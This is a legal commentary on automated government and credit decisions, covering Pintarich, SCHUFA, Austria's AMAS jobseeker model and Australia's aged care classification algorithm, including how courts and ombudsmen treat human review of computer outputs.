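Kerr noted that this protection has limits. An authority may sometimes treat its own earlier decision as having no legal effect, and decide again, if the decision contained a serious enough legal error. The Deputy Commissioner's lawyers chose not to argue this. The argument might have been strong, because the statute required someone to be satisfied that a waiver was justified and Celantano had never considered the point. Even so, Kerr's approach would make an authority identify a legal flaw in its decision, which is harder than producing an officer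 who says he meant something else.

When the letter refuses a claim, the majority's view ought to help the person who receives it, because her claim is still undecided and Australia's federal judicial review statute lets people go to court over a failure to decide. On Kerr's view, she has to challenge the refusal within the time limit.

This advantage is mostly theoretical, because she would face the gap in evidence that Sinclair described. In *Pintarich* the Tax Office won because its own officer, Celantano, testified that he had not read the letter. A department defending a refusal has good reason to say that its officer did read the letter. Sladen Legal pointed out that taxpayers could now use the same argument, claiming that an apparently clear decision against them was no decision because the officer had not taken all the relevant material into account. Kerr's view is better for most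 people who deal with government, because they can rely on a favourable letter and can challenge an adverse one without first having to show that it is a decision.

A department might even use the majority's reasoning against a claimant who appeals, by arguing that there is no decision to appeal against, but she would have a good answer. Moshinsky and Derrington said that the cases on which decisions a court can review gave them little help, because the question before them was whether the Deputy Commissioner had used his power to waive interest. They also distinguished *Polo Enterprises v Shire of Broome* (2015), in which two organisers wanted a permit for a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council granted one application, and the court held that it had also refused the other, even if no one had considered refusing it, so the losing organiser could seek review. The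 majority in *Pintarich* accepted that Finn's description might not fit every issue, which leaves room to argue that an unread refusal is enough of a decision for the claimant to challenge. Ng and O'Sullivan used the case in *Deliberation and automation* to argue for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision" in the judicial review statute.

### The High Court and the critics

Pintarich asked the High Court of Australia for special leave, the permission needed to appeal there. The court refused on 17 October 2018 because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success. Refusing special leave does not decide the legal question, so the mental-process test still rests on the judgment of Moshinsky and Derrington.

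Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called the refusal a missed opportunity. She argued that people will lose trust in government if officials can retract what a computer has sent in their name, and that those affected may have few ways to get redress unless the law changes. She also questioned whether the facts were as unusual as the majority supposed, given how widely federal agencies already used automated systems. The Tax Office's figures give her some support, since its staff had used the template 82,217 times in the year to October 2018, or about 225 times a day. Most of those letters probably misled nobody, because the problem arose only where a taxpayer also had a waiver request pending.

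Others accepted the legal reasoning more readily but objected to how the Tax Office had behaved. Woellner (2020), in *'It is a bad look'*, thought the Tax Office's position might be technically correct but considered it harsh to refuse a waiver when its own error had caused the problem. His title comes from a senior tax official's description of the affair. The Tax Institute, a professional body, argued in a published comment that the Tax Office should treat itself as bound by its own letters in such circumstances, whatever the answer to the legal question.

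The Tax Office accepted that taxpayers should be able to rely on what it tells them, and promised to review all its payment-plan letters. It also said that people should read a document in light of the surrounding facts and evidence. Sladen Legal objected that this leaves taxpayers to work out what the Tax Office has decided. The Tax Office has a point on the facts, because three days after the letter it issued a statement showing that Pintarich still owed more than $1.1 million, and he paid the lump sum in January without clearing up the discrepancy. But the deciding fact was that Celantano had not considered the waiver, and no taxpayer could have learned that from the documents.

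### When Parliament supplies the decision-maker

A legislature can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Lawyers call this deeming, because the statute treats something as true whatever the facts are. Kerr gave the example of section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011. Under the October 2024 text (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), the companies regulator, ASIC, may use computer programs under its control for any purpose for which it may make decisions under that Act, with two exceptions. A decision the program makes this way "is taken to be a decision made by ASIC", even if no one at ASIC has thought about the application.

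The Act restricts delegation to people more than it restricts the use of programs. ASIC may delegate some powers, such as cancelling a registration because the business is no longer operating, only to one of its members or senior staff. It may delegate most of the others only to staff with appropriate expertise. Section 66 sets no similar standard for a program, except that ASIC must control it, so a computer may lawfully cancel a registration in cases where a junior officer may not.

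Huggins cited a 2017 count of 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel now expects more of departments that want one. Under its March 2026 guidance, they need express legislative authority and must nominate, by position or title, someone with ultimate responsibility. This is usually the minister, the agency head, or the agency itself if it is a separate legal entity. The statute then deems the computer's decisions to be the nominee's. Departments must also consult the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a draft.

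Under the more detailed OPC version of November 2025, the legislation would usually require whoever arranges for the system to take reasonable steps to ensure that it makes only decisions a person could validly make. The legislation should also let them substitute their own decision if the computer's is not "the correct or preferable one", and OPC advised departments to consider a time limit for doing so. An authority that can openly correct its computer's decisions has less need to argue that no decision exists, but without a deadline it could wait years before taking back a decision that favoured somebody in Pintarich's position.

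The 2025 version also suggested that a department using a system to decide discretionary matters might need operating procedures listing when the usual decision-maker "would always be satisfied" on some point. This is hard to reconcile with the rule against fettering discretion, and according to the same guidance, Senate committees can be expected to check for fettering. The 2026 version omits the suggestion. In November 2025 the Attorney-General's Department was drafting a framework law with standard provisions on automated decisions that other statutes could adopt.

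None of this covers an officer who clicks "approve" on a computer's draft. OPC's definition of automated decision-making includes software that recommends a decision or prepares an assessment for an official, but its rule about express authority applies only when the system makes the decision. A department that keeps an officer at the end of the process can therefore do without a deeming provision. If she approves the drafts without thinking, no statute makes the computer's conclusion hers, and under the majority's test in *Pintarich* she may not have reached a conclusion of her own.

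## When a score is itself the decision (SCHUFA and the Austrian jobseeker system)

The judges in *Pintarich* asked whether the officer had mentally reached a conclusion, whereas EU data protection law starts from how a computer's output affects the person it describes. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be a decision, even when someone else formally grants or refuses the loan.

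### What Article 22 prohibits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both companies and public authorities. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The article is worded as a right but works as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and people who need the money can hardly consent freely, so the office will normally need a law that authorises the decision.

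People subject to these decisions also have stronger rights to information. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which is often what they want most after an unexplained refusal.

The prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes part in the decision, the prohibition no longer applies, and the extra information rights may not either. Organisations therefore have the same incentive as under the UK's Article 22C to add a person at the end of the process.

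### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German credit agency. It predicts whether someone will repay a loan by placing them in a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group has behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete entries she considered wrong.

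SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its business customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

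In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU took the conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR in turn. There must first be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. This was easy to establish once the court treated the score as the possible decision, because SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.

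Finally, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". They concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Under this reasoning, a loan officer who looks at the file afterwards cannot make the score any less automated. Her review matters only as evidence of how much the score affected the outcome.

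Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the CJEU settled the point by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The CJEU does not normally find facts itself when a national court refers a question. *SCHUFA* therefore sets a standard but gives little guidance on how to prove that a lender has met it.

The judges were mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation that neither company could be made to provide. SCHUFA could answer every request by saying it had decided nothing. The bank might have taken an automated decision, but it generally couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

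The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scores with adequate safeguards. That court had already expressed serious doubts about the relevant German provision.

### From lenders to public authorities

SCHUFA is a private company, but Article 22 binds every "controller", which means anyone, including a public authority, who decides why and how to process personal data. A benefits office that buys a risk score from a contractor is in much the same position as OQ's bank. Police and prosecutors come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

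The CJEU also refused to treat the score as a mere "preparatory act", because organisations could then avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two of them. The argument that a score is only preparatory would often succeed under Australia's judicial review statute.

"Decision" has a special meaning in Article 22 of the GDPR. A score that counts as a decision under that article does not gain any statutory power, and the official who signs the refusal still makes the administrative decision. A claimant who showed that the authority had breached Article 22 would still need a court or tribunal to set the refusal aside.

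The ruling applies to AI more easily than most of the older cases do, because the GDPR's definition of profiling covers any automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's health, reliability or performance at work. A language model that assesses a claimant's fitness for work would be profiling her, just as SCHUFA profiled OQ.

### Austria's jobseeker system

In 2016, Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, began developing a model known as AMAS to predict jobseekers' prospects. According to the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the model calculated how likely a person was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set future period. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, health impairments, caring duties and career history, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects.

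Counsellors were supposed to use the result as the starting point for a conversation, and internal guidelines left the final decision to them. They could learn things from an interview that were not included in the model, such as whether the person was motivated, in debt or without stable housing.

The grouping affected what help people could get. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could use 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures but not the expensive specialist training.

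The AMS ran a pilot from the end of 2018 and planned to make the system compulsory on 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020, Austria's Data Protection Authority prohibited the system from that date unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority's main objection was that no statute specifically allowed this kind of profiling. The authority also relied on Article 22. It accepted that counsellors had the final say, but noted that this rested on internal instructions that did not bind the AMS and that nobody could enforce. It also thought some counsellors might simply follow the profile.

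The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. The court read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. The authority had argued that shorter appointments would lead counsellors to adopt the computer's result routinely. The judges replied that whether the AMS made sure its staff used the system properly was a separate question from the system's lawfulness, and one they did not have to answer. On that approach, time pressure would hardly ever turn decision support into an automated decision, as long as the guidelines left the final decision to a person.

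The authority then appealed to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for *SCHUFA* and ruled two weeks after it. The judges agreed with the AMS that its statute described its tasks clearly enough to allow the data processing. But they held that the counsellors' final say did not exempt AMAS from Article 22, since the lender in *SCHUFA* also had the final say. The separation between the calculation and the human decision might be purely formal. AMAS might have been decisive even if training and instructions showed that counsellors did not rely on it exclusively.

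The judges left open whether AMAS was decisive. They sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors counsellors considered, to what extent, and how they were meant to use the result. If AMAS was decisive, the AMS would need a law authorising it, and the judges saw no such provision in the employment service statute.

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again, this time after examining how counsellors were meant to use the system. PPC Land reports that a counsellor always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their prospects. The software gave her an explanation of the grouping, and she could ask a specialist in her office to check a result she doubted. If she changed the result, the software could not change it back. The AMS also tracked these changes so that managers could step in if counsellors accepted the results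 routinely. The court found that counsellors were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the computer's value in each case.

The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court saw no sign that counsellors, despite the guidelines and controls, would treat AMAS as decisive.

Of the four conditions, the case was strong on authority, fairly strong on information, and weaker on time and workload, because the data protection authority had doubted that interviews would be long enough, though not that they would take place. The evidence PPC Land describes also consists mostly of rules and safeguards. Compulsory use never began, so the court could not know how counsellors would have behaved with a full caseload.

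The AMS gained little from winning. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had already had to delete all the AMAS data and that the project has ended. *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), from Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one. Eurofound adds that the ruling supports the tool's continued use, but with the project over, it can only help the AMS or another agency with a future system.

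### What makes involvement meaningful

Europe's data protection regulators issued guidelines on Article 22 several years before *SCHUFA*. Under the guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Lord Sales's rough test for AI-assisted decisions has almost the same elements.

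The guidelines focus on the reviewer, whereas *SCHUFA* focuses on the effect of the score. They usually give the same answer, but a loan officer might read every file conscientiously and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score because she considers the score the best evidence available. Her involvement looks meaningful under the guidelines, yet the score may be decisive under *SCHUFA*. The 2025 Austrian ruling in effect treated the counsellors' involvement as proof that AMAS was not decisive. That inference is sensible in most cases, but it would not hold for this loan officer.

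In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), to make the guidelines more practical. It offers questions for people who design or carry out human review to consider, and the authority stresses that it is not a checklist.

Several of the questions concern whether reviewers can see more information than the algorithm uses, and whether they can correct or disregard its data. The authority gives the example of a system that flags a payment as suspiciously large because someone misplaced a comma, an error a person would spot quickly. Another system might draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. If reviewers cannot take such things into account, the authority thinks the decision may still count as solely automated.

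The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also describes reviewers who are free to disagree but find it difficult. In one example, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer starts to doubt her impression because she can't explain it as precisely as a number. In another, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells both its programmers and its reviewers not to find for policyholders too often. A reviewer there may be able to override the algorithm, but doing so in the policyholder's favour would go against her employer's instructions.

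The authority considers human review generally easier to organise for rule-based systems than for machine learning, where it can be hard to see how the system reached its result. It also acknowledges that reviewers have their own biases and that more human judgement does not always improve a decision.

The UK has moved away from the EU's wording. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations that treat particular kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. The government runs many of these systems, so it can help define the standard its own officials must meet.

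For most personal data, the new rules allow automated decisions as long as the organisation provides the Article 22C safeguards. Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data, which includes the medical evidence in the benefits officer's disability claims. If her click does not count as meaningful involvement, the department needs either the claimant's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and another ground, such as a law that authorises the decision. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows computers to make benefit decisions, might provide that legal authority, but the department would still have to show the public interest.

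British courts may take account of *SCHUFA* but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU's legal system. Article 22A focuses on the person who takes the final decision, which makes it harder to argue that the score was itself the decision. A claimant's best argument probably rests on the duty to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

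### How to tell whether an official "draws strongly" on a score

The English phrase "draws strongly" may make the test too easy to meet. *SCHUFA* was a German case, and where the English text alternates between "draws strongly" and "a determining role", the German text uses *maßgeblich* throughout, which means something like "decisive". The Austrian courts applied the German word. An officer can draw strongly on a score and still let other evidence change her mind, and the score is then hardly decisive.

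The Wiesbaden court's finding concerned what happened to people with low scores. This is the sort of evidence to look for, and it can be very different from how often lenders agreed with scores in general.

Suppose a program recommends refusing 200 out of 1,000 benefit claims. Officers refuse 196 of those 200, and also refuse 150 of the 800 that the program would have granted. They have refused 98 per cent of the claims the program recommended refusing. A court would miss this if it looked only at the overall rate of agreement, which is about 85 per cent (846 cases) and makes the officers look fairly independent.

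The 196 claims may have been weak, so even the 98 per cent does not prove reliance. The best way to check is to have other officers decide the same 200 claims without seeing the recommendation. If they also refuse about 196, the recommendation made little difference. If they refuse only 140, the recommendation accounts for roughly 56 of the refusals. A department could run this test continuously by hiding the recommendation in a small random sample of files.

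Where nobody has run such a test, a court could look at people close to a cut-off. Jobseekers whose AMAS values fell just below the line between medium and low prospects would have had almost the same chances as those just above it, and interviews would have revealed much larger differences between people than that. If counsellors still left nearly everybody on the side of the line where AMAS had put them, that would suggest that the AMAS value determined the category.

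An officer may be relying on a model even if it is accurate. She may agree with its recommendation because the medical evidence supports it, in which case she would have reached the same result without the model. But if she agrees because the model has usually been right before, she is relying on it.

The reasoning in *SCHUFA* does not exempt reliance that turns out to be justified. A bank that follows an accurate score still leaves its customer without an explanation, which was the gap the judges wanted to close. Accuracy matters more for other questions, such as whether the official acted reasonably.

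Courts have so far paid more attention to whether there was a specific decision than to statistics. In another Austrian case, a mail-order company had checked a man's credit score in April 2019, and he later asked the credit agency to explain it. The lower court found that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by instalments or on account, and thought that was enough. The agency's lawyers objected that a score need not count just because it might have contributed to an automated decision "somehow, somewhere, at some time". In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) agreed. It held that a possible effect was not enough, and that the lower court should have established whether there had been a concrete decision about this man and whether the score had decisively influenced it.

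This rule is hard for someone who wants the explanation so they can find out whether the score was decisive. People dealing with public authorities are slightly better off, since they usually have a letter showing that there was a decision. They still have to show how much the official relied on the software, and Sinclair's point that an authority's account is nearly impossible to disprove applies here too.

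Who has to prove reliance may therefore matter more than the exact meaning of "draws strongly". Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed both points on 21 October 2026, when it ruled on four claims for more information about SCHUFA scores. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the court set aside the earlier judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden. According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), the question is whether a company makes its contract decision depend decisively on the score. SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now, but mobiFlip's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) reports that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof.

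Only weeks earlier, Janal (2026) had complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that German civil courts were mostly using new arguments to reach the same results as before the CJEU's rulings.

The GDPR already requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with its basic principles. A department that says its officers decide for themselves could reasonably be asked for its override figures, or for the results of a test in which the recommendations were hidden from officers. Without this evidence, a court has to rely mainly on instructions, training materials and what the officers say about themselves.

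## Assessors who cannot change the result (Australia's aged care algorithm, 2025–2026)

Austria's employment service won its case largely because counsellors could depart from the computer's grouping. In Australia, by contrast, an algorithm has set the level of funding for ongoing help at home since 1 November 2025, and the trained assessor who interviews each older applicant has had no power to change it.

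### How the tool reaches a result

Assessors work for organisations that hold contracts with the federal health department, worth $1.5 billion over five years (Australian National Audit Office, *Aged care single assessment system*). They record the person's answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that includes 11 clinically validated tests. An algorithm then places the person in one of eight classes in the Support at Home program. Each class has a quarterly budget, and people with greater needs get a higher class (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program*, 2025). A separate algorithm sets the person's priority category.

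The classification algorithm works in three stages. It measures what the person can do unaided, then how well their existing help meets their needs, and then adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complicated than others with similar scores. Emails and briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that the first two stages appear in the *Aged Care Rules 2025*, the detailed regulations under the new aged care statute. The third stage consists of regression equations, which give each factor a numerical weight and aren't in the Rules.

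According to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*, the department insists that the tool is a rules-based classification algorithm, not artificial intelligence. The description is partly fair, because the same answers should always produce the same class. But part of the rule was missing from the published law, so an assessor who doubted a result could not fully check it. Her position on the third stage was close to that of an officer looking at a machine-learning score.

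### Who holds the power to classify

Section 78 of the *Aged Care Act 2024* covers classification decisions. The System Governor, who heads the health department, holds this power and can delegate it. In mid-October 2025, two weeks before the Act took effect, department officials settled on a short description of the process. "Assessment delegates" would approve a person's access to services and decide their classification, using the information in the IAT and following the criteria, methods or procedures required by the Rules.

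By December the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing was describing the process differently. Its *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025), a notice the Act requires, reports that the IAT algorithm makes the classification decisions for ongoing home support and that human delegates make only certain other classification decisions. Senior officials, acting for the System Governor, had arranged this automation under section 582 of the Act. Australian statutes of this kind usually deem the computer's decision to be the office-holder's own.

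In October the delegate made the decision using the algorithm's result, and by December the algorithm made the decision. The difference hardly matters to the older person, who gets the same class either way, but it matters a good deal in law. On the October description, the delegate has a statutory power and signs a result she may disagree with, whereas on the December description she isn't the decision-maker.

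The department advised assessment organisations that an assessor who planned to recommend ongoing home support had to accept the outcome the system generated. Its briefing notes explained that the criteria in section 81-10 of the Rules were "prescriptive", so nobody could recommend or approve a different ongoing class.

Assessors could still use the software's override function to recommend residential care or short-term help such as end-of-life support, and the system would prompt them for a reason. They were not to use it to move someone from class 3 to class 4. The department planned to monitor overrides from the first day and to raise any that departed from the guidance with the organisations through contract management. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. Austria's employment service had also tracked its counsellors' changes, but to find staff who changed too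 few results.

### Why the override disappeared

The government decided to remove the override long before assessors learned of it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the decision dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which came out in May 2024. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, signed the *Aged Care Rules 2025* about sixteen months later, on 23 September 2025. As far as its emails show, the department described the law accurately when it told assessors that the Rules left no room for a different class. But because the decision came before the Rules, they don't explain why the government wanted to stop assessors from overriding the result, even though they explain why assessors can't.

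The trade publication HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had been told they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results, but that they lost this ability at launch, without public consultation. Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant on the working group that helped design the tool, regarded the outcome as a betrayal of the group's intentions.

The department prepared a message to the assessment organisations for 31 October, the day before the launch. It planned to present the change as a clarification of the assessment manual, but one entry in its own list of likely questions began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that assessors would use their judgement when filling in the questionnaire, and that the algorithm drew on data from over 22,000 assessments.

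Officials justified the restriction by citing consistency between older people and "clear legal guidance". Outsiders can't assess the legal guidance because the department withheld whole pages of the October emails as legally privileged. In a line left visible in a 19 October email, an official commented that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The context is blacked out, but the comment suggests that less than two weeks before the launch, officials were still working out what delegates had the power to do.

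According to the other suggested answers, assessors could not override the result even for First Nations people, though they could use culturally appropriate tests within the questionnaire. The answer on hardship and other extenuating circumstances described the algorithm's three stages and stressed that people with similar characteristics and needs would receive the same funding. So an applicant could describe an unusual problem to the assessor, but it would affect her funding only if the questionnaire had a place for it.

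### What the 22,000 assessments tested

The department's figure comes from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the pilot for the department, and the released documents include part of its report. The firm examined whether the data were complete, reliable and free of bias, but it did not examine the models the department built from them.

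Taylor Fry mainly considered a classification system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25 and would not set funding directly. It thought it prudent to run any such system for a period without affecting funding. It noted that a person might still make the final funding decision, and called this an important consideration in its review. Its scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. It urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion.

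The data also had gaps because assessors hardly used the cognitive tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them. This weakens the department's answer about First Nations people, since assessors can rely on culturally appropriate tests only if the algorithm built on them handles the results well.

The department tried out the tool's questions and used the answers to build the algorithm. However, Aged Care Guide reports that Senate estimates, the hearings in which senators question officials, revealed that the algorithm itself was never trialled before the rollout. Nothing in the released documents shows that the department compared the finished algorithm's classes with the judgement of experienced assessors before making those classes binding.

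Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. The errors may compound, but combining imperfect tests can also cancel some of them out. A stronger criticism in the same article is that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need, so neither the department nor its critics can say how good the algorithm is.

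### Requests for review

A person who disagrees with their classification has 28 days to ask the department in writing to reconsider it. Officials told senators that people had made 989 such requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. The monthly rate rose about fourteenfold, from about 14 to 198. The officials' figures appear in *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by David Batt, a Coalition politician who opposes the arrangement.

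Some of the rise may have other causes. The program, the Act and the classes were all new, and publicity about the algorithm probably encouraged people to complain. If assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments, as they did the previous year, only a little over 1 per cent of people asked for a review. Many of the rest were probably content, but some were probably too ill or tired to write a letter within 28 days.

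Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. This doesn't mean that 59 per cent of all classifications are wrong, because people with strong grounds are more likely to request a review and persist with it.

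It is also unclear what reviewers were correcting. A reviewer normally has to apply the same law as the original decision-maker, so if the Rules bind delegates, they should bind reviewers too. A reviewer could then correct an answer the assessor had entered wrongly and run the algorithm again, but couldn't raise someone's class on the ground that the algorithm had undervalued a correct answer. The 132 changed decisions would then mostly be evidence about interviews and data entry, and might show very little about the algorithm.

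### The comparison with Robodebt

Opponents soon compared the system to Robodebt, Australia's failed automated welfare debt scheme. On 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister in Parliament whether his reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, made the same comparison.

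Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was a scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Its software averaged a person's annual income from tax records across the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so someone who had worked for half the year and claimed for the other half could appear to owe money when they owed nothing. The government left people to disprove the debts, often with payslips that were years old. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated in this way.

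A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023 and made two general recommendations about automation. Recommendation 17.1 was that people should have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions and a plain-language explanation of the process, and that departments should open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Recommendation 17.2 was that a public body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

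Open Forum argues that the comparison with Robodebt "doesn't quite work" because Robodebt sent out notices with no human involvement in individual cases, whereas an aged care assessor interviews the older person at home. The interview is an improvement, since a good assessor will notice things that tax records can't show. But she has no more influence over the calculation than a Robodebt compliance officer did. A better distinction is that no statute allowed the government to prove a debt by averaging income, while in aged care the Rules prescribe the method and the Act lets a computer apply it.

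In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on automatic cancellations of jobseekers' payments. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) explains that the system had cancelled payments without considering the jobseeker's circumstances. Parliament had amended the law in 2022 to give officials discretion over whether to cancel, but the system continued as before. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were not lawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*. Nobody had considered each jobseeker's case, although the law required it. The aged care system differs because an assessor can consider each person's case, but the law gives her conclusion about funding no effect.

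### The Ombudsman's report on aged care

The Ombudsman announced an investigation into the IAT in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review.

The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives its main findings. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and was concerned that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman agreed with the department on the main legal point, that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions.

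The Ombudsman's finding of unreasonable administration leaves every classification in place, because an Ombudsman can only recommend changes. An Ombudsman can criticise conduct that is lawful but unreasonable, whereas a court can set a decision aside only if it finds a legal fault.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with either of the royal commission's recommendations on automation. Public information did not adequately explain how a person's answers led to a result, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". An official had anticipated this criticism in the email of 19 October 2025. Discussing recommendation 17.1, the official wrote that experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but acknowledged that the Rules left out the equations for the third stage. Both descriptions are reasonable, since an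 algorithm can be simple enough for any statistician to follow and still be unavailable to anyone outside the department.

The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch and less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce a person's result. Reproducibility is a good test of whether disclosure is adequate, because it would let a family with a copy of the answers check whether the department had applied its own method correctly.

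The Ombudsman's finding is about how the department ran the system and what it told people. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The report therefore does not show whether the algorithm underfunds older people, though critics cite it as proof that it does.

The most important recommendation was to change the law so that assessment delegates could substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The second ground is so broad that a delegate who read it literally could raise almost any classification, since more funding would be in the interests of nearly every applicant.

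### The government's case

The department argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This argument has some merit. Before the change, two people with the same needs could get different packages because they had different assessors. Assessors see only the person in front of them and naturally want to help. If the total budget stays the same, a higher class for one person leaves less for others who are still waiting. People can also be wrong when they disagree with an algorithm, so allowing overrides doesn't guarantee better decisions.

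ANAO reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. Classifying people as soon as the assessor finishes the form might help shorten that queue, while requiring a delegate to reconsider each result would lengthen it.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the department cited the 2023 pilot and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The 2024–25 assessments are still evidence that the department adjusted the algorithm using many real cases, but they don't show that the present version places people correctly.

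The department noted the recommendation for a power to substitute decisions but did not agree to it, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has announced an independent review of how the system sets classes and priorities, and plans to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

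An escalation route could answer the strongest objection to the present system, that nobody can help when the algorithm has plainly missed something. The court in *British Oxygen* upheld the Board of Trade's £25 rule because the Board would listen to anyone with something new to say, and a team that hears exceptional cases could give people in aged care the same opportunity. Much depends on whether the team can order a different class or only check the inputs, and on what counts as exceptional. The assessor, who knows the most about the person, would still have no power to change the result.

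### When there is no discretion to fetter

In *Lavender*, the housing minister lost because he had a discretion and refused to exercise it. An aged care delegate has no discretion over the class, because the Rules determine it once the assessor has entered the answers. A claimant therefore can't argue that the delegate fettered a discretion by accepting the algorithm's class. An argument that the delegate acted under dictation fails for a similar reason, since a delegate who follows the Rules is obeying the law.

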